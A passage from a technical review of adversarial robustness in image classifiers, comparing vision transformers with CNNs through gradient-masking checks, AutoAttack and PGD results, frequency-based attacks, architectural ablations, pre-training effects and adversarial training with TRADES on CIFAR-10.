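AutoAttack remains a stronger test than AAS. On a ViT-B/16 with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 59.12% under PGD-100, 54.24% under PGD-100 with AAS and 53.14% under AutoAttack. In all six comparisons with existing training methods on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under AAS. AutoAttack does not rescale attention, so better step sizes, other losses and more targets are enough to find most of the adversarial examples that PGD misses. The advantage of AAS is speed, as it added only about 5% to the running time of PGD-100.

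There is also little sign that PGD overestimates robustness more for adversarially trained transformers than for CNNs. In a short CIFAR-10 experiment by Shao and colleagues, replacing ten-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered a ViT's accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 3.8 for a WideResNet and 4.5 for a ResNet18 trained in the same way. If attention blocks caused severe gradient masking, the ViT's accuracy should have dropped noticeably more than the CNNs'.

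### Label smoothing as another possible cause

Label smoothing replaces a label that assigns 100% to the true class with one that leaves some probability for the others. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, show that it can cause gradient masking during adversarial training. For N classes and a smoothing factor δ, the target ŷ is 1 − δ for the true class and δ/(N − 1) for each of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to score i is

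∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − ŷᵢ

so it reaches zero once the model's probabilities match the softened label. With ten classes and δ = 0.75, the target is 25% for the true class and 8.3% for each wrong one. Training then favours scores that are close together and a loss that is nearly flat around the training images. According to Naseer and colleagues, this flat region hides the directions in which the model is still vulnerable.

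They demonstrated the effect with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. During training, they added random noise of up to six times the budget to each image, took one FGSM step and clipped the result to the permitted range. The model's accuracy under PGD-20 was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with label smoothing at δ = 0.75, an increase they attribute to masking. The masking was much weaker when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

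This could help explain why PGD overestimates the robustness of DeiT and Swin so much. DeiT's training recipe softens the labels and also blends them through Mixup and CutMix, and Swin uses mostly the same recipe. The distilled DeiT-B, which also learns from the single class that its teacher picks, loses 12.9 points to AutoAttack, half as many as the undistilled version. Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware minimisation, trained without strong augmentation, loses only 3.6 points.

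The evidence is indirect, though. DeiT's smoothing is slight compared with δ = 0.75, and Naseer and colleagues found the effect in a CNN with single-step adversarial training. The models in Shao and colleagues' comparison also differ in training data and augmentation. A proper test would be to train the same DeiT with and without softened labels, then compare the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

### Checks for gradient masking

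Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several common checks on CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. One of the attacks, SPSA, estimates gradients by comparing the loss at randomly chosen nearby points instead of using the model's own gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at ε = 8/255 unless otherwise noted. Every figure is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a small test set, so only large differences matter.

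| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial, FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
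| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

Feature Scatter, a published defence, passes the simplest checks: PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM does, SPSA lowers it only half a point more than PGD, and accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. AutoAttack nevertheless reduces its accuracy from 67.5% to 39.0%. The warning sign in the PGD results is that doubling the budget lowers Feature Scatter's accuracy by only six points, compared with 21.5 points for the model with PGD adversarial training.

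Each check detects a different fault, so a model can pass several of them and still have masked gradients. An evaluator should therefore run all of the checks on the same images.

1. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. This detects an attack that ended too early, but not one that follows misleading gradients. Jain and Dutta's 1,000-step run is an example of a curve that levels off too high.

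2. Repeat PGD with a different loss, such as CW or DLR. Another option is Yu and Xu's loss, which divides the class scores by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a better scaling factor for this loss and report stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These changes leave the model's predictions alone, so any additional failure counts. A drop of several points suggests that the original loss was hiding failures.

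3. Raise ε, and the step size with it, until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy above chance proves that the attack has failed only once ε is large enough for a uniformly grey image. At smaller budgets, it is a warning. Jain and Dutta's adversarially trained ViT still had some accuracy under PGD-20 at 100/255, which they blame on masking. But if the step size was the common 2/255, twenty steps could cover only 40/255. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses the same check on defences that compress images, and treats failure at large ε as a sign that robustness at small ε is genuine. Feature Scatter shows why that inference is unsafe.

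4. Run an attack that uses only queries, such as Square Attack or SPSA. If it breaks many images that PGD missed, the gradients are probably misleading. If it does not, the result says little, because query attacks are often weak. In Lovisotto and colleagues' patch experiment, a query attack left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy when PGD left 13.5% and their attention loss 2.6%.

5. Compare FGSM with PGD. PGD should leave lower accuracy at every budget, and if FGSM wins, either PGD's settings are wrong or the gradients near the image are unreliable. A large advantage for PGD is not suspicious in itself, since Gomes's undefended ResNet-18 has 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. But accuracy under FGSM should not exceed clean accuracy, as it does for the model trained with FGSM at 16/255. That model resists the single step it saw in training and almost nothing else.

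6. Run AutoAttack and look at its four results separately. Its gradient attacks can fail too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for marks on voting ballots, APGD's results on one network did not change steadily with ε. Other networks in the same study had gradients of exactly zero, and a modified DLR loss was needed to attack them.

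## Finding what causes the differences between architectures

Two public checkpoints usually differ in training data, augmentation, optimiser and length of training as well as in architecture. Write R(a, r) for the robust accuracy of architecture a trained with recipe r. The gap between a transformer T and a CNN C, each with its own recipe, then splits into two parts:

R(T, r_T) − R(C, r_C) = [R(T, r_T) − R(T, r_C)] + [R(T, r_C) − R(C, r_C)]

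The first bracket is the effect of the training recipe on the transformer, and the second is the effect of the architecture under the CNN's recipe. Public checkpoints exist only for the two models on the left, so separating the two effects requires training the transformer with the CNN's recipe. Training the CNN with the transformer's recipe would also separate them, but may divide the difference between them differently.

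Few researchers have found what causes the differences in robustness between architectures. The evidence for a proposed cause may come from an intervention, in which researchers change one factor and retrain the model, or only from a correlation across trained models. Some proposed causes are just conjectures that fit the results.

### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) criticizes earlier studies for comparing ViT-B, with about 86 million parameters, to ResNet-50, with about 25 million. It instead compares ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, which has about 22 million, with both networks trained on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. Their clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

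The comparison matches model size, training data, training length and clean accuracy, but not the optimiser or the augmentation. ResNet-50 was trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S was trained using AdamW, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

Even this partial matching shrinks the gap. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S led by 4.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the public checkpoints that Shao and colleagues tested. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar contrast. It lists two ResNet-50s with the same number of parameters but clean accuracies of 76.1% and 79.0%, a difference that presumably comes from training. That paper used five-step PGD at ε = 1/255.

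| Models | Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, public checkpoints | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 | 30.2 | 13.2 | 17.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, 100 epochs each | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Mao and colleagues, weaker ResNet-50 | PGD-5, 1/255 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Mao and colleagues, better ResNet-50 | PGD-5, 1/255 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

In both pairs of rows, about three quarters of the transformer's lead disappears when the training changes. The remaining four-point lead is too large to be sampling error in Bai and colleagues' test, which used all 50,000 validation images. It could come from the architecture or from differences that remain in the training recipes.

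Shao and colleagues defend using public checkpoints. They argue that a single training recipe could favour one architecture, so each model should have the training its designers tuned for it. That is a reasonable way to choose a model to deploy, but it can't show why one model is more robust than another.

### Replacing ReLU with GELU

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, with one attack step per update and ε = 4/255. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the training images too hard. Raising the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs increased accuracy to about 44%.

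They also trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe and replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the usual choice in transformers. ReLU outputs max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. GELU outputs xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope changes smoothly.

| Adversarially trained model | Recipe | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
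| DeiT-S | Transformer's | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |
| DeiT-S | CNN's | 59.9 | 31.9 | Not given |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | CNN's | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN's | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |

Putting the PGD-100 figures into the formula gives 8.06 = 8.42 − 0.36. By this formula, DeiT-S's whole lead over the ReLU network comes from the recipe rather than the architecture. Yet changing ResNet-50's activation function while keeping the recipe fixed also closes the whole gap. The two effects are not additive, which is common when recipe and architecture interact.

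Which architecture is more robust depends on the training recipe. DeiT-S and the GELU version of ResNet-50 tie when each is trained with the recipe that suits it, but the CNN wins by 8.4 points when both use its recipe. Training both with the transformer's recipe failed because AdamW made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable.

In their abstract, Bai and colleagues write that CNNs matched transformers by adopting "Transformers' training recipes", but the change that worked was to the activation function, which most people would call part of the architecture. They tested this cause directly by replacing ReLU with GELU. They cite earlier work that found that the abrupt change in ReLU's slope weakens adversarial training. This makes sense, since each training update depends on an attack computed from the network's gradients. The result is little evidence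 about the effect of attention, because the GELU network has no attention and does just as well as the transformer.

Bai and colleagues also did not try the activation swap under standard training, so their result can't be assumed to hold there. Evidence from existing models is mixed. Mao and colleagues credit smooth activations for the robustness of EfficientNet-B4, a CNN that kept 18.5% accuracy under their PGD attack, more than DeiT-S. But ConvNeXt-S also uses a smooth activation, GELU, and kept only 15.9% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, slightly more than ResNet-50's 13.2%.

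The same experiments show that matched training can reveal an effect of architecture when one exists. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, DeiT-S had an error score of 48.0, while the best ResNet-50 recipe that Bai and colleagues could find scored 52.3 (lower is better). So a transformer can handle damaged images better without resisting attacks any better.

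### High and low frequencies

The most popular explanation for the transformers' greater robustness concerns spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. Shao and colleagues argue that CNNs learn high-frequency patterns, which help on clean images but are easily disrupted by small changes, and that ViTs learn fewer of them.

To test this, they ran ordinary 40-step PGD, took the finished perturbation and removed some of its frequencies. With DCT for the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns, and M for a mask of ones and zeros, the filtered image is

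x_filtered = x + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x_PGD − x))

The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.01 (2.55/255). MLP-Mixer relates patches through small fixed networks instead of attention. T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens in several steps before its main blocks.

| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
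| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone defeats ResNet-50, but ViT-B/16 still classifies a third of the images correctly. This fits the explanation, but filtering a perturbation after it has been generated is a poor test of it.

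PGD optimised the perturbation as a whole, so the part that remains after filtering is not the most harmful change within those frequencies. Accuracy may therefore be far higher than it would be under an attack optimised within them. This is hard to doubt at ε = 0.1, where the low-frequency part leaves ViT-B/16 with 49.6% accuracy even though PGD could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 grey levels. The low-pass filter keeps 32×32 coefficients per colour channel, or 3,072 in total, which is also the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks that control all 3,072 values directly defeat undefended CIFAR-10 models with less than a third of that maximum change.

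The low-pass filter also keeps only 2% of the coefficients, while the high-pass filter keeps 73%, so the high-pass part should do more damage. If the two masks are squares in opposite corners, as their widths of 32 and 192 suggest, both discard patterns that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other. Straight lines along patch borders are such patterns, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw that PGD's perturbations on ViTs follow those borders. The filters may therefore remove much of what makes an attack on a ViT work. This conjecture would explain why neither part does great damage to ViT-B/16, while the whole perturbation reduces its accuracy to 0.9%.

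Filtering can also push a perturbation over its budget of ε. Suppose four pixels change by ε, ε, ε and −ε. Their average change is 0.5ε, so a filter that removes the average leaves changes of 0.5ε, 0.5ε, 0.5ε and −1.5ε. The formula has no step that brings such pixels back within the permitted range.

A better test would search within the chosen frequencies from the start:

1. Write the perturbation as δ = IDCT(M ⊙ c), and treat the coefficients c as the attacker's variables.
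2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to c, and take a step that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel changes by more than ε, multiply all of δ by ε / max|δᵢ|, which keeps it within both the budget and the frequency band.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, and run the same search on every model.

Benz and colleagues filtered the clean images instead of the perturbations. CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when the filter removed high frequencies, and ViTs lost it fastest when the filter removed low ones. So the two kinds of network rely on different frequencies, at least in these checkpoints.

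It is less clear whether reliance on high frequencies causes the difference in robustness. Benz and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer responds to filtering much as CNNs do, so if this reliance were the main cause of weakness, the Mixer's accuracy under attack should have been close to ResNet-50's. But under PGD at 0.3/255, Mixer-B/16 kept 36.6% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for the ViT-B/16 trained on the same dataset and 13.7% for ResNet-50.

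### Attacks on phase and magnitude

Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that ordinary attacks favour transformers because they mostly add high-frequency noise. They built an attack that can change frequencies directly. The Fourier transform gives each frequency a magnitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, its position. The attack multiplies the magnitudes by δ_mag, adds δ_phase to the phases or adds δ_pixel to the pixels, and minimises

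λ · L2(x′, x) − CE(f(x′), y)

where L2 measures the distance between the images and λ sets how much that distance matters. The search runs for up to 1,000 iterations, and its strength is measured by the image quality that remains.

Pixel changes were the strongest attack on both ResNets, while phase changes were the strongest on both ViTs and Swin-B. At high attack success rates, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to changes in phase or magnitude. A robustness ranking under PGD therefore applies to pixel attacks and can reverse when the image is altered in a different way.

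The reversal depends on how much the attack changes the image. Kim and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and for pixels in [0, 1] the typical change per pixel is 10^(−PSNR/20). Under phase attacks, the transformers' disadvantage disappeared for ViT and DeiT-S somewhere above 45 to 50 decibels, a typical change of 1.4 to 0.8 grey levels. In that range, ResNets were more vulnerable than every transformer to pixel attacks. Undefended models differ most under PGD when changes are about this size or smaller, so the phase results don't contradict the earlier rankings.

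Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to a band of frequencies during the search, which avoids the main fault of filtering afterwards. Against ViT-B, the high-frequency attack was the weakest and the unrestricted one the strongest, but against ResNet-50 the high-frequency attack was stronger than the unrestricted one. An unrestricted attack can make the same high-frequency changes, so the best one would be at least as strong. The unrestricted search must therefore have missed the best attack, which makes the comparison between bands informative but not exact.

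Training also affects which frequencies matter. The distilled DeiT-S, which learned partly from a CNN, behaved more like a ResNet than the other transformers did, and pixel attacks worked well on it. The undistilled version, which has nearly the same architecture, was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the ViTs.

These studies show that architecture correlates with the frequencies at which a model is vulnerable. None of them changed a model's reliance on high frequencies and then measured its robust accuracy, so the causal claim remains untested.

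### Windows, stages and stems

Under AutoAttack, Swin is far less robust than DeiT, and Shao and colleagues attribute this to Swin's local attention windows. But Swin also differs from DeiT in patch size, stages, position encoding and the class token. Mao and colleagues changed such components one at a time in DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, and retrained it. Their PGD attack used five steps of size 0.5 with ε = 1, presumably in grey levels.

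| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| Two blocks at 56×56, two at 28×28, six at 14×14, two at 7×7 | 76.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Last two blocks at 7×7 | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 |
| Convolutional stem | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Tokens-to-token stem | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 |
| Convolution inside each MLP | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 |
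| Average of tokens instead of class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 |

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, adding local windows raised accuracy under PGD from 6.2% to 9.0%, even though clean accuracy fell by three points. They conclude from the FGSM results that windows harm robustness, but PGD is the stronger attack, so the experiment does not support the idea that windows cause Swin's weakness.

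The layout of the stages is a more likely cause. The variant with two, two, six and two blocks has the same layout as Swin-T but uses attention over the whole image, and its accuracy under PGD fell to 1.9%. A variant with two blocks at 56×56 but none at 7×7 did almost as badly, at 2.3%. Like Swin, both process a fine grid of tokens in their early blocks. However, they are tiny models tested under a weak attack, and nobody in these studies retrained Swin without its early fine-grid stages.

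The same table makes the case against convolutional stems less clear. These are layers that some models use to extract edges and other local detail before the transformer blocks. Shao and colleagues found that ViT-B/16's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 was 39.8% with raw patches and 27.7% with ResNet features. They also compare T2T-ViT-14, at 12.9%, with ViT-S/16, at 48.1%. DeiT-S, at 30.2%, is a closer match for T2T-ViT-14 because it has the same number of parameters and no extra pre-training data.

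Mao and colleagues' interventions gave the same result for the tokens-to-token stem, at least under PGD, but their small convolutional stem slightly raised accuracy. The hybrid that Shao and colleagues tested puts most of a ResNet in front of the transformer, which is a much larger change than adding a few convolutions. Changing the stem therefore affected robustness in these tests, but the direction depended on which stem was used, and the effect may differ after adversarial training on ImageNet.

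Adding convolution to the MLP, so that each token also receives information from its neighbours, doubled accuracy under PGD. Replacing the class token with an average of all tokens also doubled it. Both changes make the transformer more like a CNN, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that convolution reduces robustness.

Mao and colleagues combined the convolutional stem, the 7×7 last stage, more heads, the convolutional MLP and token averaging into the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). The small version had 26.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.7% for DeiT-S. They say that the benefits of the components add up, which is true for the smallest model, RVT-Ti, under FGSM. But under PGD, RVT-Ti had 11.7% accuracy, less than DeiT-Ti with only the convolutional MLP added.

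Changes to training again improved robustness more than some of the architectural components did. In the smallest RVT, a new way of encoding position inside the attention layers raised accuracy under FGSM by about half a point. Applying random crops, flips and noise to individual patches during training raised it by more than six points.

These are the most direct tests of individual transformer components, but the attack is a serious limitation. Five-step PGD left DeiT-B with 21.3% accuracy, whereas Huang and colleagues' 20-step attack left what is probably the same model with 8.8% at the same nominal budget. Mao and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, so some of the gains could come from gradient masking, which makes PGD less effective without making the model more robust. They also report only one figure per model and do not measure variation between training runs.

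### Patch size and model size

Isolating the effect of patch size requires comparing two ViTs that differ in little else. Shao and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, both trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into 49 patches, compared with 196 for ViT-B/16.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 | 0.765/255 | 1.275/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 |
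| ViT-B/32 | 63.8 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 9.7 |

Smaller patches give a lead of 12.9 points in clean accuracy and 10.9 points at the smallest attack budget. Each model keeps about 77% of its clean accuracy at that budget, and the models are level by 1.275/255. This comparison comes close to an intervention on patch size, and it shows a large effect on clean accuracy and little separate effect on robustness.

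Patch size has a clearer effect on robustness to rotations and shifts, which an ℓ∞ test can't measure. Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched for a combination of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 16 pixels) that fooled the model. ViTs with 32×32 patches did much worse than ResNets of comparable size, while ViTs with 16×16 patches did about as well as the ResNets.

Kim and colleagues found ViT-L more robust than ViT-B, and ResNet-152 more robust than ResNet-50, under all their attacks. But Shao and colleagues found no steady benefit of size under either AutoAttack or PGD. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, the tiny DeiT kept 23.4% accuracy, more than the base version, while the largest Swin kept 4.3%, less than the tiny Swin's 6.8%. Models within each family were trained similarly, so a strong general benefit of size should have been visible.

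Shao and colleagues propose that the proportion of transformer blocks matters instead, because T2T-ViT-24 kept 20.8% and T2T-ViT-14 kept 12.9%. But this is a conjecture based on two checkpoints, and the larger model also has wider layers and nearly three times as many parameters.

### Shift invariance

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it tends to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. That could help an attacker, who can add faint copies of a misleading pattern in many places. In a linear model that sums the evidence from N separate places, each of N copies needs only 1/N of the strength that a single copy would need. The ℓ2 norm of the whole change then falls by a factor of √N.

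Benz and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of two images, each showing a black stripe on grey, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. They trained three networks with just under five million parameters each to tell the images apart, then used the CW and DDN attacks to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled each network.

| Network | CW | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
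| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The CNN needed the smallest change. Its perturbation contained stripes across the whole image, while the fully connected network's contained mainly one stripe in the centre, as the argument predicts. The ViT's perturbation consisted of square patches.

These numbers are weak evidence. Both attacks look for the smallest change, and CW found one of 27.82 for the ViT, so DDN's 59.99 shows only that DDN failed to find it. The experiment also used only two training images, so it can't show what happens in a network that has learned 1,000 classes from photographs. Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

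Other results on ImageNet don't fit the idea that shift invariance lowers robustness. Averaging the tokens makes a transformer less dependent on position, but it doubled DeiT-Ti's accuracy under PGD in Mao and colleagues' experiments. They also list 13.5% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 with extra smoothing, a method designed to make CNNs less sensitive to shifts. This is slightly higher than the better of the two ordinary ResNet-50s. Tests therefore support shift invariance as a cause in the stripe example, but its role in real images is still a conjecture.

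### Flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss L. It approximately solves

min_w max_{‖ρ‖₂ ≤ r} L(w + ρ)

where ρ is a change to the weights and r limits its size. The form is the same as in adversarial training, as Shao and colleagues point out, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the image.

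For a single patch in a ViT, the connection can be made exact. A patch x enters the network as xE, and a change δ to the patch adds δE. Changing the embedding matrix by

ΔE = xᵀδE / ‖x‖²

adds xΔE = δE, which is the same amount. A network that tolerates this change to its weights must also tolerate the change to that patch. SAM considers only one small change to all the weights at a time and doesn't target the ℓ∞ budget, so the argument makes some extra robustness plausible without guaranteeing it.

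| ViT-B/16 or the same architecture | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 | 0.765/255 | 1.275/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ImageNet only | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k first | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 81.3 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In Shao and colleagues' tests, the ViT trained with SAM leads the ordinary ViT by 20 points, the largest gain without adversarial training, and the lead holds up under AutoAttack. But the two models also differ in pre-training data and augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM. Training the same ViT on ImageNet twice, with and without SAM, would isolate it. Until that is done, there are good reasons to link flat minima to robustness, but the evidence shows only a correlation.

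The three networks share an architecture, but at the smallest budget they differ by up to 39.4 points, more than twice the gap between the public DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under the same attack.

### Does more pre-training data help?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that pre-training on larger datasets improves robustness to FGSM and PGD perturbations of one grey level. Shao and colleagues, whose experiments varied different factors, report that it does not.

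Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the same ViT and ResNet designs and changed the pre-training dataset, which is close to changing only the amount of data. Shao and colleagues used two CNNs pre-trained on huge collections of social media photographs. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, these kept 8.1% and 6.5% accuracy, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet-50 without pre-training. These results can't show that pre-training doesn't help ViTs, because neither model is a transformer and the pre-training methods differed as well as the amount of data.

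Results from Benz and colleagues suggest that the benefit of pre-training depends on the model. Under PGD at 0.3/255, ImageNet-21k pre-training raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 31.7% to 36.4%, no more than it raised clean accuracy. ViT-L/16's accuracy under the same attack rose from 23.0% to 39.9%, well above the ten-point increase in clean accuracy. A large ViT probably needs the extra data more. But the ViTs without pre-training came from another group, which used its own training recipe, so some of the difference could be due to augmentation.

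Kim and colleagues found that a pre-trained ViT-B was more robust than one trained on ImageNet alone when the typical change exceeded about 1.4 grey levels, but less robust below that, especially to pixel attacks. Benz and colleagues instead found an advantage for pre-training at the smallest budgets. More data has a real but small and unstable effect on the robustness of base-size ViTs, so a study at one budget could find either an increase or a decrease.

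### Does the pre-training task matter?

Like BEiT's masked-patch pre-training, contrastive methods need no labels. They train the network to give similar outputs for two altered views of the same image and different outputs for different images. Huang and colleagues' comparison of ViT-B/16 models comes closest to isolating the effect of the pre-training task, because its self-supervised models were all fine-tuned the same way. In that comparison, the contrastive MoCo v3 was more robust to PGD than BEiT, and BEiT was far more robust than MAE.

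The pre-training task therefore matters, but the categories "masked" and "contrastive" are too broad to predict the result, because PeCo, another masked-patch method, did about as well as MoCo v3. Changing the prediction target among masked-patch methods made a bigger difference than switching between BEiT and ordinary supervised training.

In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s, none of them masked-patch models, with a supervised one. For most of their tests, they froze each pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier on top. Their adversarial figures average the results of attacks on individual images and universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, so the figures are not comparable with PGD accuracy.

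| ResNet-50 | Clean | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 |

Three of the seven self-supervised models in the table have lower accuracy under attack than the supervised network, so the table doesn't support Çağatan and colleagues' claim that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet. SimCLR loses a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy than the supervised network does, DINO loses the same share, and SwAV loses a larger one.

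MoCo v3 and SimCLR both use a contrastive loss, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Çağatan and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing MoCo v3 with its earlier versions. The first version lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. They credit most of the first improvement to a small extra network that processes the features during pre-training, and the second to another such network and larger batches. Augmentation also changed between versions, so the comparison shows only that these changes correlate with robustness.

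Longer pre-training did not reduce robustness in their tests and sometimes improved it slightly. Fine-tuning the whole network on a new task, instead of training only a linear classifier, removed much of the self-supervised models' advantage. BEiT classifies ImageNet images only after full fine-tuning, so robust pre-trained features would not necessarily give a robust classifier.

Two of the seven methods, MoCo v3 and DINO, also have public ViT versions, so the two architectures can be compared under the same pre-training task. Replacing the ResNet with a ViT made MoCo v3 less robust and DINO more robust. With only two methods, chance differences between checkpoints could explain this. But if the result holds, whether switching from a CNN to a transformer raises or lowers robustness depends on how the network was trained.

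## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Undefended vision transformers keep almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, so robustness at that budget requires adversarial training. This is harder with a transformer than with a CNN because training can collapse to chance accuracy, and 50,000 small images are not much data for a network with few built-in assumptions about images.

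In a preliminary comparison, Shao and colleagues shrank the patches of a pre-trained ViT-B/16 to 4×4 pixels and trained the resulting ViT-B/4 for 20 epochs against seven-step PGD. They also trained a ResNet18 and a WideResNet-34-10 for 20 epochs, then repeated all three runs with TRADES, a different training loss.

| Model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PGD-7 | 77.3 | 44.4 |
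| ResNet18 | TRADES | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-7 | 80.3 | 48.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 81.6 | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/4 | PGD-7 | 85.9 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B/4 | TRADES | 85.0 | 49.2 |

The ViT and the WideResNet are about equally robust under AutoAttack, since gaps of 0.8 and 0.1 points mean little with one training run per model. The ViT is 3.4 to 5.6 points more accurate on clean images, but Shao and colleagues mention pre-trained weights only for the ViT, so pre-training on extra images may explain this lead. They also had to lower the ViT's weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0002, because the value that works for CNNs made it underfit. They suspected the ViT would need more data or longer training to outperform the WideResNet, and later work tested both ideas.

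### The TRADES loss

Ordinary adversarial training computes the loss only on attacked images. TRADES, a method from 2019, asks for a correct answer on the clean image and a consistent answer on the attacked one:

CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the model's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class 90% on the clean image and 60% after the attack. The first term is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 3 the loss is about 0.78, most of it from the divergence term. With a larger β, training gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on clean images.

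The attack in TRADES maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The gradient of the divergence is zero at x′ = x, so the attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image.

### Single-step training can collapse

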